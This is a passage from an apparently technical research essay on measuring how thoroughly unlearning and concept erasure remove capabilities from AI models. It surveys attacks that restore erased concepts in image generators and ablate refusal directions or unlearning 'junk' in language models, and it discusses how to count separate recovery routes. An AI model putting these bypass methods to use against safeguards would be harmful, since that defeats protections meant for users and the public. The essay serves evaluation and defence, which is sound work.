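A limit on the size of the change brings the slice method even closer to the count of directions. A random slice with d of the D dimensions captures on average a fraction d/D of the gradient's squared length. The best step of length ε within the slice therefore achieves a change of about ε‖g‖√(d/D). Setting this equal to the required change γ gives a minimum slice size of

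d* = D × (γ/(ε‖g‖))².

This is D divided by the maximum number of orthogonal directions. The two measurements are equivalent when the model behaves linearly and the step size is limited. For the coding vectors, this would be 2,048/800, or about 2.6, so a random slice of about three dimensions would usually contain a vector of length 20 that makes the model write code.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, 2023) tested this relation in image classifiers of several sizes. They restricted attacks to random d-dimensional slices of the D-dimensional input space and varied d and the permitted change ε. When the change was measured by ordinary distance, the success rate depended almost entirely on ε√(d/D), as the linear calculation predicts, so an attacker with a quarter of the dimensions needs twice the permitted change to succeed as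 often. For a large classifier of photographs, success dropped sharply only when the slice covered less than about 10% of the dimensions.

So measuring the slice size for an unlearned model with a limit on the step gives another estimate of the margin. Without a limit, as in the work of Fort and colleagues, the measurement gives some information about the shape of the region, but it includes inputs so far from normal text or images that nobody would use them except in an attack.

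### Many starting points for one erased image

Image generators provide the closest evidence about unlearned models. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise, called the seed, and removing a little of the noise at each step, guided by a text prompt. Unlearning in these models is called concept erasure, and it aims to stop them from generating, for example, churches or pictures in the style of Van Gogh.

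Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, tested whether an erased model could still produce a specific image of the erased concept from some seed. They used nine erasure methods and six concepts on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose seeds consist of 16,384 numbers. For each picture, they ran the generation process backwards to find a seed, then ran it forwards from that seed and compared the result with the original. The erased models reproduced the pictures closely for every method and concept. The seeds were also about as probable as those for ordinary pictures, so the models could in principle draw them by chance.

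They then looked for several seeds for the same picture. The image generator has a decoder, which turns a compressed description of an image into the image. For each of ten unrelated photographs, they started from its compressed description, adjusted the description until the decoder produced the erased picture, and worked backwards to a seed. They did this for five pictures per concept, and every picture had at least ten distinct seeds.

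Rusanovsky and colleagues looked for ten seeds, and they point out that each further unrelated photograph would provide another. The seeds are not independent of each other. Their average cosine similarity was between about 0.2 and 0.4, depending on the concept, while two random seeds of this size would have a similarity close to zero. In one example, all ten seeds lay at nearly the same distance, about 152, from the seed found directly from the picture, and Rusanovsky and colleagues infer that the seeds lie on a sphere around it. But in a space with 16,384 dimensions, independent random seeds also lie at nearly equal distances from each other, about 181, so the equal distances are little evidence of how the model stores the concept.

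More seriously, the method may not detect knowledge at all. The original model, before any erasure, gave almost the same results as the erased models. An image classifier recognised a church in 88% of the pictures that the original model regenerated from multiple seeds, compared with 86% to 94% for seven erased models. Either the erasure removed nothing that this test can detect, or the test can make a model reproduce any picture, including pictures of things it never learned.

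One of their checks suggests that the second possibility is partly right. They cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and had a model with churches erased reproduce the scrambled picture, which no model has learned. After they put the patches back in order, the picture's measured match with the word "church" was only 10% lower than the original's. But the reproduction was much less accurate and its seed less probable than for the intact picture, and a church classifier no longer recognised it. The test therefore responds to what the model has learned, but can also partly succeed on a picture the model has not learned.

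The differences between seeds may also come more from the decoder than from the part of the model that erasure changes. The search gets ten different starting points by finding ten compressed descriptions that the decoder turns into nearly the same picture, and it does this before the noise-removal process is involved. The experiment lacks a control model trained without churches. If such a model also had ten seeds for every church picture, the count would not be evidence about unlearning.

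### Other routes in image generators

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens*, count orthogonal directions directly in image generators that have had concepts erased. They work with token embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the model's input. For each erased concept, they learn an artificial word that, when included in the prompt, makes the erased model generate the concept. This word's embedding is a sum of existing words' embeddings with weights of zero or more. They then remove the component along this embedding from the embedding of every word in the vocabulary and learn another artificial word from what is left, so its embedding is orthogonal to the first. They usually repeat this until they have five artificial words.

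Each of the five embeddings can bring the erased concept back, and the words with the largest weights are often recognisable. For "church", they include activities that take place in churches and names from the Bible. This makes it less likely that the embeddings are artefacts of optimisation. Chen and colleagues chose five because it made the attack strong without too much computation, so five is not an estimate of how many such embeddings exist. Five orthogonal vectors can all have a cosine of up to 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 with the same direction, so five strong directions may have a single cause. Chen and colleagues show that projecting out the space spanned by the five embeddings makes the erased models harder to attack, including with other methods, which is better evidence of a shared cause than the count. They do not claim that this space is unique or that it contains all the model's information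 about the concept.

Counting different kinds of route may be more informative than counting many directions of the same kind. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object and three artistic styles. They distinguish methods that destroy a model's ability to generate a concept from methods that only steer the model away from the concept when the prompt mentions it.

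The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. In the second column, the attacker optimises an artificial word. In the third, the attacker optimises a text prompt. In the fourth, the original model carries out the first 10 of 50 steps and the erased model finishes the image. In the fifth, the experimenter adds extra noise during generation and keeps the best of several attempts. The last column gives the percentage of unrelated concepts that the erased model still generates recognisably.

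| Erasure method | Artificial word | Optimised prompt | Completion | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2 | 26.8 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 65.9 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 31.8 | 16.6 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 58.2 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| Task vector | 6.2 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 6.3 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

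With an ordinary prompt, all seven methods look successful, since the concept appears in at most 4.4% of images. The original model scores about 78%, so a threshold of one tenth of that is 7.8%. By that standard, all four routes are open for UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u, three for RECE, two for the task vector, one for STEREO and none for gradient ascent.

The ranking of the methods depends on the route. RECE resists optimised prompts better than the task vector does, but it is far more vulnerable to artificial words and to completion. STEREO resists three of the attacks but fails when the original model has started the image. Testing only one attack would have missed these differences, which is a good reason to count routes of different kinds.

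However, methods with fewer open routes generally do more damage. The two with the fewest score lowest on unrelated concepts, at 52.2% and 52.8%, compared with 75.0% for UCE, so part of their apparent depth may come from a general loss of ability. Success through the completion route is also ambiguous, because the original model has already put some of the concept into the unfinished image, and a model that had never learned the concept might still be able to finish it.

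### Measuring dimension in an unlearned language model

None of these studies measures the dimension of the inputs that restore a forgotten capability in an unlearned language model. Jacob G-W studied a model that had not undergone unlearning, Fort and colleagues and Godfrey and colleagues studied image classifiers, and the evidence on erased concepts comes from image generators. Benchmarks such as *TOFU* and *MUSE* do not measure this dimension either.

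This would not be hard to try. An experimenter could add ten soft tokens (adjustable vectors) to a question. In a model with 4,096 activations per token, these span an input space of 40,960 dimensions. The experimenter would optimise the vectors within random slices of this space, using some of the forgotten questions and testing on others so that the vectors can't succeed just by encoding the answers. The result would be the number of dimensions a slice needs for the answers to return.

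An optimised input can force an answer out of a model that never learned it, so the experimenter would also need to measure the retain-only model and the model before unlearning in the same way. Suppose the required slice has 5 dimensions before unlearning and 65 in the retain-only model. An unlearned model that needs 60 would be close to complete removal by this measure, and one that needs 12 would not. If the four results were converted to the dimension of the set of inputs that work, they would all lie between 40,895 and 40,955 and would be hard to tell apart.

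Hidden gradients could distort this measurement as well. The search inside each slice follows the gradient, so a misleading gradient would make the model seem to need a larger slice and to have unlearned more deeply. One check is to take inputs that elicit the answers from the model before unlearning and try them on the unlearned model. If they work, the slice size measured on the unlearned model is too large.

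## Testing whether two routes are separate

There can be far more open routes than separate ones. Most of the effect of the 800 coding vectors probably comes from one shared direction, and ten open languages or fifty open paraphrases might have a common cause too. Two routes are separate if someone can close one without closing the other, so the most direct test is to close one and try the other. A less direct test is to check, across many unlearned models, whether the same ones are vulnerable on both routes.

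### Closing one route and trying the other

Suppose routes A and B have residual access of 0.60 and 0.50. The experimenter closes A, perhaps by unlearning further on A's inputs or by ablating a direction that A relies on, and then measures both again. If A falls to 0.05 and B only to 0.48, B does not depend on what the experimenter changed. If B also falls to 0.05, either the routes share a part or the intervention damaged the whole model. A test of unrelated knowledge should reveal such general damage.

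Each pair of routes has to be tested in both directions. Shao and colleagues found that unlearning in English nearly wiped out the Bengali score, while unlearning in Bengali left much of the English score intact. Here unlearning in English closes both routes, so a strict count treats them as one. Testing ten routes this way takes ten interventions and 90 follow-up measurements.

Most of the evidence on whether internal directions are separate comes from studies of how chat models refuse harmful requests. Refusal resembles suppression, since the model often has the knowledge but doesn't output it. The directions in these experiments mediate the refusal rather than encode the knowledge, so ablating one of them is a route to the withheld answer.

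### Refusal cones

In 2024, Arditi and co-workers traced refusal to a single direction, which they found by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Ablating this difference-in-means direction made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead. They adjusted a random direction until it met three conditions: ablating it makes the model answer harmful requests, adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it barely changes the answers to harmless requests. They then extended the search from single directions to cones. An N-dimensional cone consists of all the vectors

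r = w₁b₁ + … + w_N b_N,

where the b's are mutually orthogonal directions of length 1 and the weights w are zero or more, but not all zero. In two dimensions, this is the quarter of the plane between two perpendicular arrows. Every vector in a refusal cone should control refusal, so the search also tests random mixtures of the b's.

Wollschläger and colleagues checked each cone by drawing 256 random vectors from it and ablating them one at a time. They report cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest vectors in a cone performed worse as its dimension rose, especially in small models, and those in Gemma 2 2B failed badly at five dimensions. Larger Qwen models seemed to support larger cones, possibly because they have more activations per token (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 1,536 in the smallest).

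A five-dimensional cone does not necessarily contain five mechanisms, just as five orthogonal embeddings can share a single cause. Every vector in the cone has a cosine of at least 0.45 with d, the direction through the cone's middle, so adding any of these vectors would induce refusal even if d alone caused it.

The ablation results are harder to explain with d alone. If the activations lie along d, ablating b₁ removes only 20% of the component along d. Unless refusal collapses when its signal weakens by 20%, the success of ablation is evidence that more than d is involved.

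A further experiment on Gemma 2 2B supports this. Wollschläger and colleagues drew several vectors from the model's four-dimensional cone and kept the best result for each request. As a control, they ablated one fixed direction and sampled the same number of answers with some randomness. Varying the vector worked better when there were few attempts, so some vectors probably work on requests where others fail. With many attempts, the randomness mattered more than the choice of vector.

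### Orthogonal directions can still interfere

Orthogonal directions are guaranteed to be separate only within one layer. Ablating one leaves the other unchanged in that layer, but the next layer can mix them. Suppose the activations are x = (3, 2) and the next layer adds twice the second number to the first, making it 3 + 2 × 2 = 7. If the experimenter ablates the second direction, x becomes (3, 0). The first number is still 3 in the original layer, but in the next layer it is now 3 instead of 7.

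Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interference in Gemma 2 2B. They trained a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction, ran 128 harmful requests through the model, and recorded the cosine between the activations and each direction at every layer. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. Ablating an orthogonal refusal direction also strongly affected the difference-in-means direction in two other models.

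They therefore propose a stricter condition. Two directions u and v are representationally independent if, at every layer l under study,

cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, u) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ with v ablated, u) and cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, v) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ with u ablated, v).

The ablation applies at every layer, so effects that accumulate across layers show up in the cosines at later layers. Exact equality is not achievable in practice, so the search minimises the squared difference between the two sides. It does this only over the first 90% of the layers, because a penalty too close to the output constrains the model's answers too much.

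Because this condition uses cosines, two directions can fail it without influencing each other. For example, x = (3, 4) has a cosine of 3/5 = 0.6 with the first axis. Ablating the second axis leaves (3, 0), which raises that cosine to 1, although the component along the first axis is still 3. The problem is small when each direction accounts for only a little of the activations' total length, as is usual in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it would be sensible to report the components as well as the cosines.

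### Searching for further independent directions

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for five directions one at a time, each independent of the difference-in-means direction and of all those found before it. Results varied a lot between runs, so they trained five candidates for each direction and kept the best. All five directions suppressed refusal significantly better than random vectors, but later directions were less effective. This decline may have occurred because each new direction has to satisfy more constraints, which makes the search harder, or because the models contain only a few independent directions. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

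If the directions control different parts of refusal, ablating several should work better than ablating one. In Gemma 2 2B, success rose with each additional direction. It took four to outperform the difference-in-means direction, and each one after that added less. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such improvement, so the gain doesn't come merely from removing more directions.

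An independent direction might still be irrelevant to ordinary use if no text could affect it. To check this, Wollschläger and colleagues appended text to harmful requests, optimising it both to elicit compliance and to weaken the first independent direction. The text weakened the direction considerably, which shows that inputs can affect it. The attempts succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction itself. But since the text was also optimised for compliance, some of the successes may have had another cause.

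### Alternative routes and joint barriers

Ablating two directions together helps show how they are related. Suppose that ablating either one alone makes a model answer 36 of 100 harmful requests. If the model still answers 36 when both are ablated, the two routes open the same requests and probably share a mechanism. If it answers 72, each route opens a separate set of requests. If it answers more than 72, some requests stay blocked until both directions are ablated, and for those requests the directions are successive barriers on one route.

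The two arrangements have opposite implications for depth. If removing any one of a block's four parts is enough, there are four routes through it and the suppression is fragile. If all four have to be removed, there is one route, and it is harder to find. The results from Gemma 2 2B are consistent with a mixture, since ablating each direction has some effect alone and a larger effect in combination. A list of the requests that each ablation unlocked would show how much of the gain comes from each arrangement, which success rates alone do not show.

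The testing method carries over to unlearning, but the number of directions it found does not. Developers train a model to refuse without trying to remove the knowledge, so finding several refusal mechanisms does not show that an unlearned model has several ways to recover a fact. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained all their directions towards the same target answers, which they had generated using the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that this may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms, and that undiscovered regions may also control refusal.

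### Directions that work and directions needed

The single-direction account and the cones can be reconciled, because many directions can each control a behaviour even if only one is needed. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) measure the number needed in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They define steering dimensionality as the dimension of the smallest subspace that reliably induces a behaviour when added and suppresses it when ablated. Control should improve as the subspace grows to that dimension, then level off.

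They built subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions with three methods, for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. One dimension was enough to control whether the models refused harmful requests, and different methods produced distinct directions that worked about equally well. But when the models were instructed to refuse everything, even five dimensions did not reliably control refusal.

Ablating the subspace for safety refusals also had little effect on these general refusals. Under the intervention test, this is evidence that the two mechanisms are separate, because disabling one left the other working. The reverse test isn't possible with these subspaces, because ablating the subspace for general refusals had little effect even on general refusals in Llama and damaged the text in Qwen. The evidence therefore covers only one direction. It also comes from just two models and a few ways of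 building a subspace, so a better search might still find a small subspace that controls general refusal.

### Eleven directions with a shared core

Directions can look distinct and still have mostly the same effect. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including refusals of hate speech, unanswerable questions and requests that treat the model as human. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly orthogonal.

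Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same result. At the reported strength, each one made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals, with some directions producing warnings about harm and others producing reminders that the model is not human.

The ablation results were less uniform. The table shows the percentage of previously refused harmful requests that each model stopped refusing. The mixed direction is computed from prompts of all 11 kinds.

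| Model | Weakest single direction | Median single direction | Strongest single direction | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 73.5 | 87.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1 | 19.5 | 39.1 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 14.1 | 81.1 |

A simple model explains how one mixed direction can succeed where most of the 11 fail. Suppose each direction consists of a shared part and a part of its own, and any two directions have a cosine of 0.5. Each direction then has a cosine of √0.5, or 0.71, with the shared part, so ablating one direction leaves half of the shared part. Averaging the 11 directions mostly cancels their individual parts. The average has a cosine of 0.96 with the shared part, so ablating the average leaves only about 8% of it.

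The single directions may also be poor estimates. Joad and colleagues computed each one from 32 prompts of the relevant kind and 32 harmless ones. Wollschläger and colleagues had over a thousand harmful prompts, and ablating their difference-in-means direction succeeded 79% of the time on Gemma 2 9B, though on different requests. Averaging over many kinds of prompt reduces noise and cancels the individual parts, so the table probably overstates how distinct the 11 directions are.

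Joad and colleagues analyzed the directions with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found a small core of features common to all the kinds of refusal and a longer list specific to one or a few kinds. Counting 11 routes would be wrong here, but ablating the safety direction left some refusals of the non-safety kinds in place, so counting exactly one would also be wrong.

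Other results also suggest one dominant mechanism with smaller ones alongside it. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, found a dominant refusal direction in Llama 3 8B and several smaller directions that strengthen or weaken it. The smaller directions represent features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories. If a role-playing prompt works only by weakening the dominant direction, it is not a separate route. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, report that ablating several closely related directions together suppresses refusal better than ablating one.

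### Backups that switch on

Closing a route can change which other routes exist. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for features whose ablation makes the models comply with harmful requests. Of the 110 features they found in Llama, 77 were inactive on those prompts, as were 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma.

Prakash and colleagues found that ablating inactive features made a difference. When they left those features out of the ablation, the number of successful prompts fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. They conclude that some features stay dormant until earlier ones are ablated, then become active and keep the refusal going. This is called the hydra effect.

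If stored knowledge has similar backups, closing one route may open another that was closed at the start, and the first count would then be too low. A route that works after another is closed is good evidence of separateness only if it also worked before. The experimenter therefore needs to test routes both before and after each closure, and should search for new ones each time.

One way to look for backup routes is to test the components outside the main mechanism. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) identifies, in each of four models, a minimal set of components that reproduces at least 88% of the effect of steering all the candidates. These sets contain 28% to 48% of the candidate components. Steering only the excluded components had a weak effect in two models, at 17.8% for Mistral-3.2-Small and 34.6% for Qwen3-4B. The paper takes this as a sign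 that these two models encode refusal more redundantly. An equivalent test for unlearned knowledge would disable every known route at once and measure what remains.

### Comparing attacks across many models

Interventions of this kind take a lot of work and require access to a model's internals. The alternative is to collect results from many models and see which attacks succeed on the same ones. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for hazardous biology in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, saved eight checkpoints for each method, and added one published model, for a total of 65 unlearned models.

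Each model was tested with 11 attacks. Five changed only the input, and six changed the model's activations or weights. Each attack was designed to work on any question, to avoid forcing particular answers out of a model. An attack's success was measured by how much it raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio.

The results form a table with a row for each of 65 models and a column for each of 11 attacks. Che and colleagues subtracted each column's average, so each entry shows how much better or worse an attack did on a model than it did on average. They then multiplied each row by the square root of the model's unlearning score, which is high if the model lost its biology knowledge and kept its other abilities. Variance depends on squared values, so this makes a model's influence proportional to its score. The best model made by representation rerouting scored 0.96, and the best made by TAR, a method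 meant to resist tampering, scored 0.09, so the first counts about ten times as much as the second.

Finally, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of columns that vary most across the rows. One component would be enough to describe two attacks that gained the same amount on every model, but two attacks with unrelated gains would require two. Three components explained 89% of the variance in the table. The first mainly separated two kinds of fine-tuning on biology texts from all the other attacks.

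In a parallel test of attacks that try to elicit harmful answers, three components explained 96% of the variance across nine models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. The small number of models makes that figure less impressive, because once each attack's average is subtracted, the results for nine models can vary in at most eight independent ways, however many attacks are tested.

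### An effective number of attacks

The three components differ in importance, so it helps to summarise all of them in one number. Each component has an eigenvalue λ, which measures how much of the variance it explains. The effective number is

N = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

N equals n when n components explain equal amounts of variance and the others explain none, and it is close to 1 when one component explains nearly all the variance. Peleg and colleagues' effective rank instead divides Σλ by the largest eigenvalue, so it doesn't depend on how the rest of the variance is divided among the other components.

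Suppose the first three components explain 60%, 20% and 9% of the variance, and the other eight share the remaining 11% equally. The squares of these shares add up to about 0.41, so N = 1/0.41, or about 2.4. These shares are invented, apart from the 89% total for the first three. Given that total, the 11 attacks amount to between about 1.3 and 3.8 effective attacks. N is lowest if the first component explains 86% by itself, and highest if the first three are equally important.

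Published correlations allow a tighter estimate for the five attacks that change only the input. Each pair of these attacks had a correlation between 0.78 and 0.97 across the 65 models. If each attack carries equal weight, Σλ is 5 and Σλ² is the sum of all 25 squared correlations, including each attack's correlation of 1 with itself. N therefore lies between 25/(5 + 20 × 0.97²) = 1.05 and 25/(5 + 20 × 0.78²) = 1.46, so trying all five attacks reveals little more about how the models differ than trying one. The attacks that change the model correlate less closely with one another and with the input attacks.

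### Why this is not a count for one model

These effective numbers describe differences among 65 models, so they can miss a route that is equally open in all of them. Suppose an attack raised accuracy by exactly 30 points in every model. Subtracting the average would leave only zeros in its column, before and after weighting, so the attack would add nothing to N.

Two attacks can also succeed on the same models without sharing a mechanism. If each unlearning method closes both routes or neither, the attacks are perfectly correlated across models, but someone could still close one route separately. Conversely, attacks with little correlation across the 65 models may depend on the same block in one of them.

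The choice of models also contributes to the correlations. The checkpoints come from different points in the unlearning process, and an early one may have lost little knowledge, leaving less for any attack to restore than a later one would. This alone would make the attacks look related. Weighting by unlearning score reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. The 65 models also come from only eight methods, so they provide far fewer than 65 independent cases.

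Che and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit models through related mechanisms. Their analysis is consistent with that conclusion and is useful for choosing a varied set of attacks. But it relies on variance across models, so it can't be applied to a single unlearned model, which supplies only one row of the table.

A similar analysis within one model, with a row for each forgotten question and a column for each route, could show whether the routes recover the same facts. Easy questions would probably come back on every route, so the experimenter would have to adjust for difficulty, for example by subtracting the model's score on each question before unlearning. Even then, a high correlation between two routes would only suggest that the pair should be tested by intervention.

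### One block with many ways around it

Closing routes one at a time may reveal that dozens of them bypass the same block, so they count as one separate route. The unlearning may then be shallow, even though a count of one suggests that it is deep. If a single internal change produced all the forgetting, reversing that change may restore the whole capability.

LUNAR (unlearning via neural activation redirection) retrains a single matrix in one layer so that questions about the forget set produce activations that normally accompany "I don't know". The change acts almost entirely along one direction. In a test on Llama 2 7B with facts from invented legal contracts, the unlearned model answered about 5% of the questions correctly at the first attempt. Undoing the change along that direction, using the original model for comparison, raised this to 100%. When the direction was estimated without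 the original model, accuracy rose to 45%.

Further training that rewarded correct answers also got the same model past the block, raising first-attempt accuracy to 60%. It mainly changed earlier layers and left the altered matrix largely alone. An audit that listed these recoveries separately would count several routes, although all of them get past the same altered layer. The contracts are synthetic and the facts were probably stored in a simple way, so recovery may be harder for knowledge from a model's original training.

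RMU is only partly like this. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* examines a version of Zephyr 7B that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity. On questions about these subjects, its activations contained a large component that the original model lacked, and its answers were gibberish. Removing this component restored fluent text and recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and 45% in cybersecurity.

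The post therefore divides RMU's effect into a shallow part, which floods the activations with what the post calls "junk", and a deeper part, which remains after the junk is removed. The deeper part accounts for 29% of the lost accuracy in biology and 55% in cybersecurity. These figures are upper limits on what RMU removed, because another intervention might recover more. The post suggests that training may have made neurons that once contributed to the answers produce junk instead, but preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

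The number of blocks is also uncertain because the intervention removed two junk directions at once, one for each subject. If removing the biology direction alone restored only biology, the model would have two separate blocks. If it restored both subjects, the two directions would share an effect.

The same repair can succeed or fail depending on how the unlearning was done. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them. They trained the networks to stop outputting one feature, and measured detection by how well the output ranked inputs with that feature above inputs without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

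One experiment froze the part of the network that compresses the features, so suppression could change only the reconstruction. Restoring a single number, the output's bias, raised the detection score from 0.505 to 0.815, close to the 0.853 measured before suppression in a similar group of networks. A different change also made the output larger but gave a score of 0.159, because the output responded more strongly when the feature was absent. A larger output alone therefore doesn't show that the knowledge has returned.

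When the compressing part could change as fast as the rest of the network, restoring the bias gave a score of only 0.501. A simple classifier's score on the compressed numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511, although more flexible classifiers still found traces of the feature. The frozen networks were bound to keep the information, so their recovery was expected. But both kinds of network had stopped reporting the feature, and the difference between them showed only when the bias was restored. Samanta and colleagues also found that training the other 15 outputs could weaken the suppressed feature inside the network, even without training the feature's own output.

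Anyone counting separate routes in a language model therefore also needs to report how much access to the capability remains through each route and how large a change opens it.

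## Comparison with attack success rate, and estimating routes not found

Researchers usually report resistance to recovery as an attack success rate, the share of attempts within a stated search budget that bring the capability back. A count of separate routes instead measures how many things a developer would have to fix to stop the attacks.

### One strong route or many weak ones

Suppose an attacker tries n routes once each, and route i succeeds with probability pᵢ. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one route succeeds is

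P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

One unlearned model might have a single open route that succeeds 90% of the time, and another might have twenty separate routes that each succeed 11% of the time. An attacker who tries all twenty succeeds with probability 1 − 0.89²⁰ = 0.90, so the two models have the same attack success rate. But if the developer closes one route in each, the rate falls to 0% in the first model and only to 89% in the second. The first model needs just that one repair, while the second probably needs a different unlearning method.

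Models with equal counts can differ just as much. Five routes that each succeed 12% of the time give an overall rate of 47%, and five at 80% give more than 99.9%. Routes also differ in who can use them, since one may need only a reworded question and another may need access to the model's weights. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) similarly note in *An Upper Bound on the Probability* that ten software defects behind an obscure settings menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen.

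Even when routes are separate, the formula can overestimate how many facts they recover together, because they may bring back the same easy facts. Suppose half the forgotten facts come back 22% of the time on every route and the other half never do. Each route succeeds 11% of the time on average, but trying all twenty recovers only about 50% of the facts, not the 90% calculated from the formula. It is therefore better to measure the overall rate directly than to calculate it from the rates for single routes.

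### The search budget

The same formula applies to repeated attempts on one route. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With a 1% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a published comparison of two ways to make Llama 2 13B comply with harmful requests. Huang and co-workers reported 89% success for their own method and 31% for GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which searches for a string of tokens to add to the request. For each request, their method drew eight responses at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and kept the most promising one, while GCG got only one response. The gap between 89% and 31% is therefore weak evidence about which attack is better.

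Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a setting that makes its responses very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of 17 specialised attacks, the best reached a success rate of 88% on the same model and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the comparison is approximate, but a specialised attack should at least outperform repetition before anyone counts it as a new route.

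A count of open routes also depends on the attempt budget. A route with a 1% chance of success per attempt will probably look closed after ten attempts and open after 392. Someone with 4,000 attempts could try 400 routes ten times each or ten routes 400 times each, and the two searches would produce different counts for the same model.

Grading errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect answers, a model that always answers incorrectly will appear to leak on 72% of questions after 128 attempts at each. Even with one attempt per question, grading errors can make two equally successful models look different. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, both models have a true success rate of 50%, but a grader that is right 80% of the time on each gives them rates of 60% and 46%.

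Apart from such errors, a larger search cannot lower an attack success rate or a count of working routes, so both are lower bounds on what a better search would find.

### Repeated sampling after unlearning

*Leak@k* measures how much more an unlearned model reveals when someone asks the same question k times. Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so they miss answers that the model gives only occasionally. The study drew 200 answers per question and calculated the expected result for smaller numbers of attempts. If c of the 200 answers leak the fact, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one of them is

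1 − C(200 − c, k)/C(200, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With only two leaking answers and k = 128, this is 87%.

The table shows results for *TOFU*'s fictitious authors on Llama 3.2 1B. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of questions for which at least one answer implied the correct one. The last two convert the results to residual access. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO, and LoUK is another unlearning method.

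| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers | Residual access, 1 answer | Residual access, 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8 | 63.5 | 88.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Retain-only | 16.9 | 38.0 | 62.2 | 0 | 0 |
| GradDiff | 26.1 | 57.0 | 83.5 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 47.6 | 74.5 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 30.7 | 55.2 | −0.50 | −0.27 |
| LoUK | 4.9 | 20.4 | 60.2 | −1.01 | −0.08 |

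*Leak@k* presents the rise in scores between 1 and 128 answers as evidence that unlearning fails. Much of that rise must come from guessing, because the score of the retain-only model, which never saw the facts, rises from 16.9% to 62.2%. The increase in NPO's residual access, from 0.31 to 0.47, is real but much smaller. At a threshold of 0.40, this route would count as closed with one answer but open with 128.

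The budget can also change which method looks better. LoUK leaks less than BLUR-NPO with up to 64 answers but more with 128. The number of answers doesn't fully describe the budget. With sampling restricted to the most probable tokens, those making up the top 20% of the probability, leakage stayed nearly constant however many answers were drawn.

These results show that the independence assumption can be far from the truth, because some facts come back much more easily than others. If every question had a 20.6% chance of leaking per answer, NPO would leak on 84% of questions after eight answers, but it actually leaked on 47.6%. Even after 128 answers, about a quarter of the questions have not leaked.

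Repeated sampling is harder to interpret on multiple-choice tests, because eight random guesses among four options have a 90% chance of including the right one. *Leak@k* reports growing leakage for RMU on WMDP-Bio's multiple-choice questions, but the similar trend in the model's free-form answers is better evidence.

### Why the variety of attacks matters

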